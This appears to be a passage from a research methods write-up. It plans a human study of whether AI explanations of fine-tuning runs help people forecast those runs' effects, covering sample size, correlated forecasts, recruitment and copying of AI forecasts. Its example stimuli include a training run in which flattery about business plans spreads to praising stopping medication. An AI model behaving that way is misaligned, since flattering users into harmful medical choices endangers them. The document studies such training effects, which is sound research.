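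Twenty forecasts from one person are not independent, since some people are better forecasters than others. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of social-science results and found that people who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others. If the correlation between one person's forecasts is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of

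1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

That makes about 1,030 forecasts per condition, or 52 people, and 260 people for all five conditions.

This is enough to compare the AI's explanation with the data alone, but not for every comparison. In the invented results, the AI's explanation beats the explanation from another run by only 5 points. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70% takes about 1,380 independent forecasts per condition, or 200 people with the same correlation. Detecting a 10-point difference on just the ten forecasts about new datasets would take 68 people rather than 52.

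### Why shared training runs add to the problem

Everyone in a condition forecasts runs from the same collection, and an explanation may be excellent for one run and useless for another. If all participants saw the same 20 runs and the AI happened to explain three of them unusually well, recruiting more people would help us estimate the benefit of those 20 explanations more precisely, but would tell us little about the benefit of explanations for other runs.

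*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that when an analysis ignores this, the rate of false positives rises as participants are added, potentially towards 100%. Chen and colleagues' forecaster provides a small-scale example of the problem. One of its four signals, the model's failure rate before training, was clearly significant when they treated all cases as independent (p = 0.003), but not when they allowed for cases sharing a dataset (p = 0.09).

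Let J be the number of runs, n the number of people per condition, and τ the standard deviation of the true gain from one run to the next. If every run appears in every condition, the standard error of the average gain is roughly

SE = √(0.065/n + τ²/J)

The 0.065 combines the variance of a single forecast with the factor of 2.9. To detect a 10-point gain 80% of the time, the standard error has to be about 3.6 points. If τ is 20 points, which is a guess that a pilot should replace, the study needs these numbers:

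| Different training runs | People needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough |
| 40 | 239 |
| 80 | 85 |
| 120 | 70 |

With 20 runs, the second term alone gives a standard error of 4.5 points. *Power contours* (2019) makes the same point about experiments in general, that the number of items limits what a study can detect even with infinitely many participants. So 52 people is a minimum that assumes a very large supply of runs, with each participant still forecasting only 20 of them. Small fine-tuning runs are usually easier to add than researchers, although each new run also needs a new human explanation.

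The analysis should estimate separate effects for people, for runs, and for how much each run's explanation helps. Researchers should specify the main comparisons in advance. It would be sensible to claim success only if people predict better with the AI's explanation than with either the data alone or an explanation written for another run.

### Whether there are enough experts

Even 260 researchers is ten times as many as Wen and colleagues recruited. Their experts took nine minutes per question, so 20 forecasts would take each person three hours. Wen and colleagues paid $50 for typically about 80 minutes of work. At that rate, three hours from each of 260 people would cost just under $30,000. Recruiting that many researchers is harder than paying them. One incentive is authorship, which *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026)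 offered to the researchers who predicted and explained its results.

Doubling each person's forecasts from 20 to 40 lowers the minimum only from 52 people per condition to 44, because extra forecasts from the same people don't average out the differences between people. It is more efficient to have everyone first forecast 20 other runs from the data alone, then adjust the main results for how well they did. If skill on those runs carries over fully to the main test, 28 people per condition would match the original 52. The study would then need about 140 people in total, each working twice as long as in the 20-forecast design. It would also still need many runs, because the adjustment reduces only the noise from differences between people.

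The team could also recruit less eminent participants. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope found that experts' citations, academic rank and field did not improve their forecasts of an experiment's results. Experts as a group forecast better than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. Some non-experts, whom the researchers identified in advance, outperformed the experts. DellaVigna and Vivalt likewise found that expertise in a field did not raise accuracy, and that more confident forecasters were less accurate.

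This is a good reason to admit doctoral students and engineers, but not to replace researchers entirely. Both studies concern social science, and neither tested how much people gain from reading an explanation. A newcomer might forecast as well as an expert from the data alone but gain less from a technical account of the run. The team should therefore randomly assign similar numbers of experienced and inexperienced people to each condition and report the two groups' gains separately. If it can find only about 100 people, it should use two conditions instead of five.

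### Whether easy questions inflate the scores

If everyone can see that the flattery run will increase flattery about business, that question raises accuracy in all five conditions but doesn't raise the gain. Easy questions also shrink the measured gain. If half of the questions are obvious, an explanation that adds 20 points on the other half adds only 10 overall.

A pilot group that sees only the data can identify questions that nearly everyone gets right, and the custodian can then remove most of them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends a pilot, preregistration and tasks of carefully balanced difficulty. But keeping only the questions that the pilot group got wrong would fill the test with freak results that no explanation of the data could have helped anyone predict. The final set should cover a range of difficulty and include some questions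 on subjects that the explanations leave out.

### Whether participants just copy the AI

If the AI's own forecasts are right 70% of the time, a participant who repeats them will also score 70%. That score would look like the improvement the study is designed to detect, but the participant may have understood nothing. Paleka and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which a language model matches human forecasters by finding and copying their published predictions. They suggest measuring how much a model improves on the human forecasts.

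Once the AI has finished its explanation, it should give a probability for each question, hidden from participants. The explanation should also leave out probabilities and overall verdicts such as "highly misaligned". Participants could still copy forecasts made in words, such as "the flattery will probably reach medical advice", but researchers can measure this by comparing participants' answers with the hidden probabilities. Participants who copy will be wrong on the same questions as the AI. Those who combine the explanation with their own reading of the data should catch some of the AI's errors, and might predict better than both the AI and the group given only the data.

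Agreement with the AI doesn't prove copying, since a participant may understand the run and reach the same answer. The new datasets distinguish copying from understanding better because they give her nothing to copy. If she scored 70% by repeating the AI, her score should fall to about 60%, which is what people score with the data alone. It should stay above 60% if she has learned why praise for bad business plans can turn into praise for stopping medication.
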